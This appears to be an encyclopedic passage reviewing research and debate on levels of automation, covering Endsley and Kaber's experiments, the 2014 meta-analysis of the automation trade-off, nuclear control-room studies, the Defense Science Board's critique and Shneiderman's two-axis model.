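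Machines do not always follow the sequence either. When Brooks's program pulled on the nut to test whether it was free, the action produced information. An analyst could classify the pull as information acquisition or as action, or could divide the job into steps so small that the sequence starts again at each one. Dividing the job works, but the profile then describes one small step and is of little use for understanding how the machine removes a nut.

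Ruscio and colleagues raise the related objection that a practised person may respond to a familiar pattern directly, without separate stages of analysis and choice. They also note that even experts can find it difficult to tell some types and levels apart. A designer assigning levels has to decide where sensing ends and perceiving begins, for example, and that may take a psychologist's expertise.

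The four functions also depend on one another, so designers cannot set their levels independently. A computer that dims an aircraft on the display has already classified it as unimportant, so a high level of information acquisition takes some of the decision away from the controller. Ranking conflicts by urgency comes close to deciding what the controller does first. The panel also observed that the higher decision levels rule out manual action, since at those levels the computer executes its own choice. Some combinations of levels are therefore impossible, and others give the computer more influence over the decision than its decision level suggests.

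The profile is still useful. The two imagined centres have different strengths and weaknesses, which the ten-level scale alone would not show. The four functions are more useful for finding such differences than for describing how people think.

### The criticism and the authors' reply

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, attacked the whole practice of dividing functions between people and machines. "MABA-MABA", a nickname for lists like Fitts's, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that refining such lists cannot help, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adopt new skills and routines, rather than simply replacing a person in part of a job. In their view, designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of who does what.

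Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that automation changes human activity and can require people to coordinate in new ways. The disagreement is over whether a procedure that starts from a list of functions can deal with such changes. For example, Ruscio and colleagues note that if a machine carries out more of the action, the person may have to supervise it, a new task that was not on the original list. Supervising also involves acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so it would need its own profile. The procedure can cope if designers list the functions again after every change, but not if they only adjust the levels.

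The primary criteria also concern a single operator's mind and skills. The panel had also worried about teamwork and communication, and Sheridan had worried about operators' sense of responsibility. A design could satisfy all four primary criteria and still leave two controllers unsure which should answer an alert.

Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and questioned the criteria themselves. They argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation were "folk models", everyday explanations that sound scientific but have little evidence behind them and that no observation could disprove. Such explanations can be circular. If the only evidence that a pilot lost situation awareness is that the pilot made a mistake, then the loss of situation awareness does not explain the mistake.

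Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supported all three concepts. They argued that the concepts can be refuted by evidence, measured through behaviour, physical signs and self-reports, and distinguished from performance. They also accused their critics of factual and conceptual errors about the 2000 model.

Independent measurement answers the charge of circularity. For example, a researcher can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask a controller where the aircraft are. The answers may be poor even though the controller has made no mistake so far, or good even though an accident has just happened. Independent measurement defends the design procedure less completely. Of the four primary criteria, it covers situation awareness and workload directly, and complacency only through the related idea of trust. Being able to measure these things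 also does not show that a system's profile predicts them. Researchers can find that out only by comparing people who use systems with different profiles.

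## What experiments found, 1995 to the present

Early experiments compared people working with automation to people working without it. They showed that people who had been watching a machine did badly when they took over from it, but did not show whether less automation would have done less harm. From about 1990, researchers gave people different levels of automation for the same job. In many of these experiments, they also made the automation fail and measured how well people coped.

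### Taking over from an automated adviser

Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness most of these researchers use, published one such experiment with Esin Kiris in 1995. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. Depending on the condition, they decided alone, received advice, had to approve the system's choice, could veto it, or left the decision to the system. These conditions correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 of the ten-level scale. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

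People who had used more automation took longer to decide after it failed and had lower situation awareness, although they did not find the work consistently easier or harder. Those at intermediate levels decided faster and had better situation awareness than those who had handed over the whole decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the lower situation awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking. A person who only watches, unlike one who has to approve a route, does not have to consider whether the route is good.

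The result supported what Bainbridge had argued from other people's studies. It also suggested that designers might avoid the out-of-the-loop problem by choosing a middle level of automation instead of giving up automation.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared intermediate levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They wrote their own ten-level scale, which specifies who performs each of four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

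| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
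| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At level 3 of this scale, batch processing, a person picks a command and the computer carries it out, an arrangement that was hard to classify on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Like the 1978 scale, this one names only some of the possible combinations, ten out of 81.

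Thirty people worked at various levels of automation in a computer simulation of a fast-changing control task, and the automation failed several times. Automating implementation helped them most during normal work but made them worse at recovering after a failure. A designer who looked only at normal work would therefore have automated the function that people most needed to keep practising.

Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. One likely reason is that people had to think of their own options and also read and compare the computer's. Bainbridge had noticed the same double burden in operators who checked a computer's advice. The experimental result is a problem for any single scale, because performance need not rise or fall steadily from one level to the next. Levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 share the generation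 of options, while levels 7, 9 and 10 give it to the computer.

When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. The gain in awareness was unexpected, because the reasoning of the 1995 experiment implies that people who stop choosing should become less aware. Endsley later suggested that automation can free attention for watching the situation, and that the gain disappears when other tasks compete for that attention.

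The next experiment does not fit this explanation well. In 2000 David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley tested several levels of automation on a simulated telerobot, the kind of machine for which Sheridan and Verplank had written their scale. The operators again had only one task, so they had no other work to take up the attention that automation freed. More automation reduced their workload and somewhat improved routine performance, but this time it also reduced their situation awareness, and they did worse when they had to go back to manual control.

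### The trade-off hypothesis

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-type model, named this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The proposed explanation for the worse performance is a loss of situation awareness. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the hypothesis with a computer that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but leave them in more trouble if it makes a mistake.

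Even if the hypothesis is true, more automation can still be better. Suppose that a more automated system saves ten minutes on each routine job but adds 200 minutes whenever it fails. If it fails in a proportion *p* of jobs, the average saving is 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* minutes per job. This is positive as long as *p* is below about 4.8 per cent, or one job in 21. An office could accept that trade-off for a photocopier. In an operating theatre, where one bad recovery from a failure may cause a death, the acceptable failure rate would be far lower.

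The calculation depends on how much worse recovery becomes with each step up in automation. If recovery stayed equally good up to some high degree of automation and then collapsed, designers could automate up to that point without losing safety. If it declined steadily, every gain in efficiency would reduce safety.

### The meta-analysis of 2014

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two systems, but the tasks and the automated functions differed between experiments. To make the results comparable, the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, which combines type and level and is lowest for manual work. A system has a higher degree of automation than an otherwise identical one if it automates some function at a higher level or if its automation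 extends to a later function.

By this rule, the second of the two imagined air traffic centres is more automated than the first, because it has the same level of decision selection and higher levels of everything else. The rule cannot rank a system with a high level of information analysis and a low level of decision selection against one with the reverse. Onnasch and her colleagues acknowledged this, and none of the 18 experiments compared two such systems. Designers nevertheless face this choice, and the National Research Council panel had recommended one of the two options.

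Few of the original papers reported how large the effects were, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the results. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A pair of systems in an experiment agrees if the more automated system also had the higher score, and disagrees if it had the lower one. In the simplest case, tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Three systems make three pairs, so if two agree and one disagrees, tau is 1/3. Onnasch and her colleagues treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, then averaged tau over the experiments.

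The table gives five of the experiments and the averages. Three of the five are described above. In another, by Manzey and colleagues (2012), people had to keep a changing process on target. In the remaining one, by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), air traffic controllers used an aid for detecting conflicts. A positive number means the outcome rose with the degree of automation.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
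|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | No data | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Endsley and Kaber | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Manzey and colleagues | 0.91 | −0.82 | −0.91 | −0.71 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all experiments with data | 0.51 (16 experiments) | −0.34 (9) | −0.24 (12) | −0.29 (11) |

The averages are all in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Routine performance improved with automation in 12 of 16 experiments and got worse in only one. Performance after a breakdown got worse in five of nine, showed practically no relation to automation in three and improved slightly in one. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 and rose in two. The evidence on workload was weaker still. Endsley and Kaber's experiment was scored as showing that workload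 rose with automation, which is puzzling because they reported a lower workload when the computer made the selection.

Onnasch and her colleagues wrote that the results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the hypothesis, which seems too strong. They used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. When effects in either direction count, only the benefit in routine work clearly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tau also measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much, so an average of −0.34 could reflect effects as small as a second's delay or as large as a disaster.

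If the averages are right, they weaken the case that a middle level of automation avoids the trade-off. Onnasch and her colleagues found no degree of automation below which people gained the benefits without performing worse after a failure. Each increase in automation seemed to add to both the benefits and the losses after a failure.

### Where recovery gets worse

Some increases in automation appeared to do more harm than others. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. In these six, average tau for routine performance was 0.68, somewhat higher than in the full set. For performance after a breakdown it was −0.90, far worse than the −0.34 in the full set. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation takes over some or all of the choice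 of what to do. They linked this to a finding from memory research that people remember things better if they produced them themselves.

They advised that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery matters. This allows less automation than the National Research Council panel did, which had accepted computers that suggest a single action. Such a computer already helps select the action, so the panel's preferred arrangement lies on the riskier side of the boundary.

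The boundary makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers looked for it after seeing the overall results, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance. The figure of −0.90 depends on the only two of the six experiments that supplied data on recovery after a complete breakdown, and these came from overlapping research groups in Berlin (Manzey and colleagues, and Juliane Reichenbach and colleagues). The boundary also fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's experiment, where people recovered badly after losing the automation that carried out the task, and were more aware of the situation when the computer did the selecting.

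### Nuclear control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would hold for professionals doing realistic work. Their theoretical reason was that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so nobody can predict how people will perform in a complex system from how they perform in a simple one.

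In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies relevant to levels of automation from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. The project had run experiments in full simulations of nuclear control rooms for decades.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed. None of them had worked with automation that ran a whole plant. The researchers expected many out-of-the-loop problems and looked for them in performance scores, measures of situation awareness, video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also watched the crew and pressed a button whenever they seemed to have lost track of the process. The researchers found 17 probable cases, but after specialists examined each one, Jamieson and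 Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The crews did not work with a less automated version for comparison, so the study could not show whether they would have done even better with one.

A study from 1998 raised the more basic problem of how to measure the level of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification by counting how often automatic devices acted, how long they ran and how often operators did a device's work by hand. The result depended on the formula used to combine these measures. Suppose that in one scenario a single controller runs for 60 minutes, in another 20 automatic sequences run for a minute each, and in both the operators make five one-minute interventions. Subtracting the number of manual interventions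 from the number of automatic ones gives −4 for the first scenario and 15 for the second, so the second counts as more automated. Subtracting minutes instead gives 55 and 15, so the first counts as more automated. By trying different formulas, Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the level, but in a working plant somebody has to infer it from thousands of events.

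The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how far a computer automated written operating procedures. In the first, at the French electricity company EDF, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. Automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or how they handled failures, so the study found the benefit expected from the trade-off but not the harm. However, the participants worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the computerised procedures. It is also unclear how expert they were, since Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

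The second study from 2002 became the main evidence against the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report how licensed operators carried out procedures in a full simulator. Eight crews of three worked with paper-like manual procedures and with three increasing degrees of computer support, each time in a different version of the same scenario:

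1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 small valves that control larger ones. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew could solve the problem by closing a second valve, called a block valve.
2. A separate fault, such as a steam leak, brought the relief system into use. With one valve stuck open, the crew had to act quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.
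3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty valve once more.

Some crews found the solution early, some late and some never. But the degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well they responded, or on their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### The dispute over the nuclear experiment

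Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation had not failed. The hypothesis is about people whose automation breaks down or misleads them, but here a valve in the plant got stuck while the computerised procedure was working correctly. Helpful automation might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

The objection is fair for the hypothesis as Onnasch and her colleagues tested it, because they counted only complete breakdowns of the automation when they measured recovery. But it makes the hypothesis less useful, because real automation often stops when something outside it goes wrong, and operators still have to carry on without it. This procedure stopped that way when the valve would not close. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures.

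Wickens and colleagues also doubted that the experiment had measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators might also have worked out what mattered only towards the end, after any confusion had passed. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had also included indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to notice that the automation was wrong. They are right that this is a double standard, but a rating of importance made afterwards is still weak evidence that awareness rose at the time.

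Another objection was that an experiment with only eight crews may have too little power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, therefore added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series. The enlarged analysis had a power of 0.94, and there was still no sign that automation affected response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

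The operators themselves reported more difficulty working with the more automated procedures and more out-of-the-loop problems, and these effects were statistically strong. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had played this down. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that people may dislike automation because it is new to them, and that experiments would be unnecessary if researchers could trust opinions. Both sides have a reasonable point. The crews may have noticed a risk that did not happen to show up in four scenarios, or they may have worked harder to compensate for automation they disliked.

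The remaining objection, which has no good answer, is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It therefore covered only one side of the trade-off and could not show whether automation had helped in the first place.

Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis means. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction, which a few well-designed experiments can refute. In Endsley's reading, more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely but does not always cause them. Her version is more plausible but harder to test, because its supporters can count any failure to find the problems as an exception unless they specify how much more likely the problems become and in what kind of work.

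### Other evidence from professionals

Like the nuclear crews, the participants in three experiments with military personnel or air traffic controllers did not show the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed to these experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, where Onnasch and her colleagues had recorded no significant gain in routine performance and no significant loss of situation awareness in any of them. In one, by Calhoun and colleagues, more automation made routine performance significantly worse, which the hypothesis does not predict either. But the experiments were small. By Endsley's count, the one by Calhoun and colleagues had six participants and another had three for each level of automation. The third, by Metzger and Parasuraman, had 20 controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, though the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

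A fourth experiment with professionals did support the hypothesis. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested commercial pilots in a full simulator. With more automation, the pilots did better in routine conditions and worse when the automation failed. The trade-off can therefore persist even with expert participants in a realistic setting.

Later work has not settled the matter. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants, a task similar to the one in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment. High automation improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload but lowered their situation awareness. Research on cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises is also divided. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some researchers found that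 partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

Endsley also reviewed a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that 58 per cent involved pilots who were out of the loop or lacked situation awareness. This shows that the problem occurs among trained professionals, but not how often, because the list leaves out flights on which automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident.

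### What a few hours in a simulator leave out

An experimenter who gives people the same task at different levels of automation can tell whether the level itself changed their performance, which a list of accidents cannot show. Most of the experiments tested one person at one console for a session of hours. The skill loss that worried Bainbridge takes much longer, and a student who learned the task that morning has no long-practised skill to lose. The decline they measured must therefore come mainly from lost awareness and attention, so experienced operators' performance could decline more over the long run.

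It could also be lower, because operators can prepare. Bainbridge had recommended regular practice, and airlines and power plants use simulators for this purpose, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by letting them experience automation failures. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore measured how badly people recover when they are unprepared, and a good employer would try to improve on that.

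Failures are also far too common in the laboratory. An experimenter with two hours cannot wait for a fault that happens once in five years, so participants often face several in one session. The nuclear crews faced a stuck relief valve in each of their four scenarios. People tend to miss the first failure and notice later ones because by then they expect them. Averaging over repeated failures can therefore hide poor performance on the first, which may be the only one in a real plant.

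Experimenters also decide how much work each person has. If automation makes the task easier, the participant keeps the lighter workload until the session ends. An employer may instead give the operator three more machines to watch, or cut the crew from three people to one. The operator's workload may then return to what it was, with less attention for each machine, even though each machine's level of automation has not changed.

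## The dispute over whether levels are useful, 2002 to 2020

Some researchers concluded that levels leave out too much to be worth using, because an operator's job can change greatly while the level of automation stays the same. Others tried to improve the levels.

People disagree partly because they use levels for different purposes. An engineer can use them to describe a system, to predict how well people will work with it, or to decide what to build. A description only has to be accurate for the system it describes, while a prediction has to hold for systems that nobody has tested. Deciding what to build requires good predictions and a reason to prefer one outcome, such as a faster controller, to another, such as a better-informed one.

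### The substitution argument

In 2002, Dekker and Woods attacked methods based on substitution, which treat a function as a part that engineers can move from a person's job to a machine. Fitts's list is the best-known example of these methods.

A designer who gives some of the functions on such a list to a machine assumes that the rest of the job will stay the same. Once people have adapted to the machine, the list no longer describes the job, and a more detailed list would go out of date in the same way. Dekker and Woods called the real effects of automation "qualitative", meaning that automation changes the work itself as well as how much of it people and machines each do.

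For example, when a controller speaks an instruction to an aircraft over the radio, every pilot on the frequency hears it and learns something about the traffic nearby. A computer that transmits the instruction to that aircraft alone performs the function on the designer's list, but the other pilots no longer hear it. Somebody then has to decide whether they need that information and how else they could get it, a problem that didn't exist when controllers spoke the instructions.

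In 2008 Parasuraman and colleagues complained that the word "abracadabra" caricatured their model. Designers who follow the model revise their choices as they go, so the substitution argument is strongest against a designer who divides up the functions once and never revises the division.

The argument is much weaker against levels used as a description, because an observer can still record whether the controller or the computer chooses each instruction after everyone has adapted to a new system. The argument is partly right about prediction. Laboratory experiments found that people tend to recover worse from failures when machines do more of the job, so some effects of automation follow a pattern. But experimenters measure only the effects they have thought of. A study of controllers using different levels of automation would miss effects on the other pilots unless the experimenters had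 decided to test them too.

Dekker has since extended the criticism to Fitts's original comparison of people and machines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which he wrote with Erik Hollnagel, traces training, design and automation back to Fitts and describes them as remedies meant to make people perform more reliably, like machines. If the comparison was the original mistake, a scale with more levels repeats that mistake. Still, a designer has to decide whether the controller or the computer sends the instruction, which is difficult without comparing them in some way.

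### The Defense Science Board's advice

US military drones needed far more people than planners had expected, and a Defense Science Board task force put part of the blame on levels. The task force had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" paid for by the Department of Defense (DoD). Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department stop using the levels.

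According to the task force, military planners had turned Sheridan's levels into roadmaps for development. They based milestones on what the computer had to do to reach a given level, when they should have looked for the best combination of human and machine abilities. As a result, developers neglected the displays that would have let operators confirm that a vehicle was pursuing the mission's priorities. The vehicles coped badly with unforeseen conditions, and the services had to add staff to fill the gaps.

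Robin Murphy, a roboticist who co-chaired the task force, had already formulated a "law" about this, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes. According to this law, any robot will fall short of the level of autonomy its designers aimed for, which will worsen a lack of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for handling the problem. Designers who expect the robot to manage alone have little reason to provide for that coordination.

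The task force also objected that a vehicle has no single level of automation. A drone may follow its route by itself while one person interprets its video and another decides where to point its camera next, and this division of work changes for landing. Talk of levels also encouraged commanders to imagine machines beyond anyone's control. The task force replied that neither systems nor soldiers are fully autonomous.

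It proposed that designers examine each system in three ways instead:

- **By rank.** A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans for several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation. Software could help all of them, but the military had mostly automated the vehicle.
- **By phase of the mission.** Software might plan the route beforehand, watch for changes that make the plan obsolete during the flight, and land the aircraft and sort its data at the end.
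- **By trade-off.** Adding automation can improve one aspect of performance and damage another, in the five ways shown below.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected situations, and the ability to cope with surprises | The system breaks down outside the conditions it was built for |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking thoroughly that it still applies | People and machines stay locked into a bad plan |
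| Impact | Central control, and action spread over many units | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Perspectives | The local view, and the overall view | Too much data slows decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

The drones illustrate the first trade-off. Planners had expected 20 patrols for tasks such as reconnaissance, but the aircraft were so capable that commanders came to want 85, around the clock. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. At that rate, 85 patrols would need 14,450 people. The aircraft's level of automation does not reflect this need for staff, because it covers only the work that the designers had in mind.

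Supporters of levels can answer that the task force was criticising a misuse of levels. Sheridan and Verplank's table covered a single decisive step, and the four-type model gives one system several levels. The task force wrote that Sheridan had meant to provide a vocabulary for the state of an interaction at a given moment. It also described autonomy as a continuum that starts with complete human control, so it did not reject ranking altogether. Levels can therefore still describe a drone if analysts rate each function separately in each phase of the mission.

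The drawback of this defence is that fewer systems share a rating as the ratings become more detailed, so an engineer can learn less about a new system from an old one. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, warned that researchers who keep adding separate hierarchies and changing levels may end up with a unique description of every case.

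The proposed replacement was also unfinished, and the task force offered it only as a starting point. It listed things for designers to consider but gave no rule for choosing between two designs. Its definitions needed work too, because the task force's list and table give "impact" and "perspectives" opposite meanings. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the department's group for autonomy research, still presented the framework as background.

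### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who had criticised the wording and order of the ten levels, turned the general advice about joint work into a method. They argued that a designer needs to know how the person and the machine depend on each other, which a division of labour does not show. For example, two people carrying a heavy table do the same work at the same time, but each needs to be able to tell where the other is about to step.

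Their method, interdependence analysis, is part of an approach they call coactive design. It works roughly like this:

1. Break the job into subtasks and list the abilities that each requires.
2. Choose who might perform each subtask. Rate whether that party can do it reliably alone, can do it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it.
3. Rate whether the other party's help is necessary, would make the work more reliable, would make it more efficient, or is impossible.
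4. Wherever one party might help the other, work out what each has to be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Repeat this with other choices of performer.

In Brooks's program for removing a nut, the computer decided on its own whether to give the nut another half turn, which is close to level 7. To show what the method adds, the table gives a hypothetical analysis of the job with the computer as the performer wherever possible.

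| Subtask | Can the computer do it? | How can the operator help? | What does the design need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nut | No | By guiding the hand to it | A camera view and a way to steer the arm |
| Turn the nut | Yes | No help needed | Nothing more |
| Judge whether the nut is free | Usually, but not if the force limit is wrong | By checking the picture | The measured force shown beside the limit, and a way to order another turn |
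| Notice that the thread is stripped | No | By noticing that the nut turns without coming off | A count of the turns so far, and a way to stop the program |

The last row matters because a nut with a stripped thread may turn forever and still resist when the arm pulls. Brooks's program would keep detecting too much force and starting again. An operator who saw that the arm had made 40 half turns would suspect a problem, but one who saw only "turning nut" might not. Both displays inform the operator after each action, so both fit level 7. The level correctly describes who decides on the next turn, but it doesn't specify the information the operator needs to notice the problem and step in.

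The method needs more information than a scale does. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, notes that designers must already have a plan of the work and data on what each party can do. He therefore recommends the method for detailed design and testing, not for the first sketch of a system. The number of ratings also grows quickly as parties are added. If every party might perform every subtask or help with it, a job with 20 subtasks requires 80 ratings for two parties, one for each pairing of performer and party on each subtask. It requires 180 for three parties and 2,000 for ten.

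Shneiderman rejects the approach for another reason. He denies that computers are teammates or "co-active partners" and thinks designers should treat them as devices that people operate. Jamieson and Skraaning likewise warned against replacing one narrow model with another that explains everything in terms of teamwork or trust. But the method does not depend on the teammate metaphor, since the operator needs the count of turns whether the arm is a colleague or a tool.

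A more serious limitation is that the analysis still starts with a list of subtasks and a judgment of who can perform them. If operators change how they work once they have the arm, as Dekker and Woods would expect, somebody has to redo the analysis. Even so, the analysis gives designers more specific guidance than a level does, because the last column of the table lists things they can build.

### Shneiderman's two axes

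Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected that the ten-level scale runs along a single line from human control to full automation, so more automation always means less human control. He argued that this had misled designers, including readers of his own textbook, which had repeated it. He proposed measuring human control and automation on separate axes, which gives four combinations of high and low.

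| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A surgical robot that lets the surgeon cut more precisely |
| **Low human control** | A mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman thought that designers should usually aim for both high human control and high automation, especially for complex tasks that nobody fully understands. He made exceptions, accepting low human control for airbags, which have to inflate before anyone could approve it, and low automation for pianos, which people play partly for the satisfaction of mastering them.

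He also thought that designers could give too much control to either automation or people. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on one sensor, and the company neither described the system in the pilots' manual nor trained pilots to override it. Unlimited human control allows deadly mistakes too, so aircraft have a device that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

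Whether more automation means less human control depends on what one is rating. The surgeon can have more automation and more control because the surgeon decides where to cut, while the robot refines the movement of the instrument. For a single decision there is a trade-off, since the robot cannot have the last word on where to cut if the surgeon has it. The ten levels were written for a single decision, so Shneiderman's argument does not refute them. It does show that they should not be used to conclude that a highly automated operating theatre leaves the surgeon with little control.

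Shneiderman's diagram also does not distinguish between having control and being able to use it. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley described an "automation conundrum". As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. A pilot might therefore have all the switches needed to override the computer and still not know when to use them.

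Wickens was more optimistic, and argued in a presentation for NASA that transparency, which means letting people see what automation is doing and why, can make failures easier to handle without reducing automation's benefits. He asked whether this might be a "free lunch". If it is, designers can increase both automation and people's usable control, as Shneiderman hoped, but they would have to show this for each system.

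Shneiderman was less fair to the four-type model, which he read as implying that full automation is the goal. Someone can rank systems by how much they automate without wanting them all to be fully automated. The National Research Council panel had used an early version of the model to recommend that computers do no more than make suggestions for risky decisions.

### Kaber's critique and the responses

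David Kaber, who had published a ten-level scale with Endsley in 1999, also came to doubt such scales. According to EE World, he opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with an article on the "presumptive aspects" of these frameworks, meaning what they take for granted.

In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning set out several of Kaber's doubts about the frameworks. The frameworks assume that people handle information in certain stages, but operators of complex systems may not behave this way. They also assume that a given level affects people consistently, but individual experiments had produced conflicting results. Kaber suspected that the outcome depended on more than how people process information.

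He still wanted to keep the levels, because he found them handy and saw no suitable replacement. He proposed making them more detailed. For each level, researchers would record people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. A designer could then look up the likely effects of choosing that level.

Christopher Miller, a researcher on human-automation interaction, doubted that more detail would make even the descriptions accurate. Miller (2017) argued that the ways people and machines work together vary continuously and along many dimensions, so any set of levels groups different arrangements as if they were the same. His example was an e-mail filter that might delete obvious junk without telling anyone, move doubtful messages to a folder for the user to check, and leave the rest alone. No single level fits the whole filter,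 and Miller argued that assigning a level to each stage of its information processing would still hide what it was doing.

Airlines had found the same problem in practice. According to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, cited by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines first defined a strict hierarchy of levels for their pilots. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-planning computer separately or in combination, so using only the autopilot is not clearly a higher or lower level than using only the automatic throttle. After some experience, the airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

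Miller's point applies to every classification, since people group things to ignore some of their differences. Levels remain a reasonable shorthand for one decision, or for comparing two systems that differ in one respect. They fail as descriptions when a system combines many features that people can switch on independently.

The sharpest disagreement was about prediction. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber that researchers could simplify the idea of a degree of automation in some respects and elaborate it in others. Kaber reports that Wickens wanted the revised model to account for sudden changes in how people respond from one level to the next. This would help if, for example, people recover much worse once a computer starts to select actions.

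Jamieson and Skraaning thought that the necessary data would never exist. They quoted Price, who in 1985 had made the same prediction about function allocation. The Airbus scheme, for example, has six levels for each of four functions, which allows 1,296 profiles. Even if most of these were impossible or uninteresting, researchers would have to test the rest with different tasks, operators and failures. Kaber's more detailed levels would require even more data.

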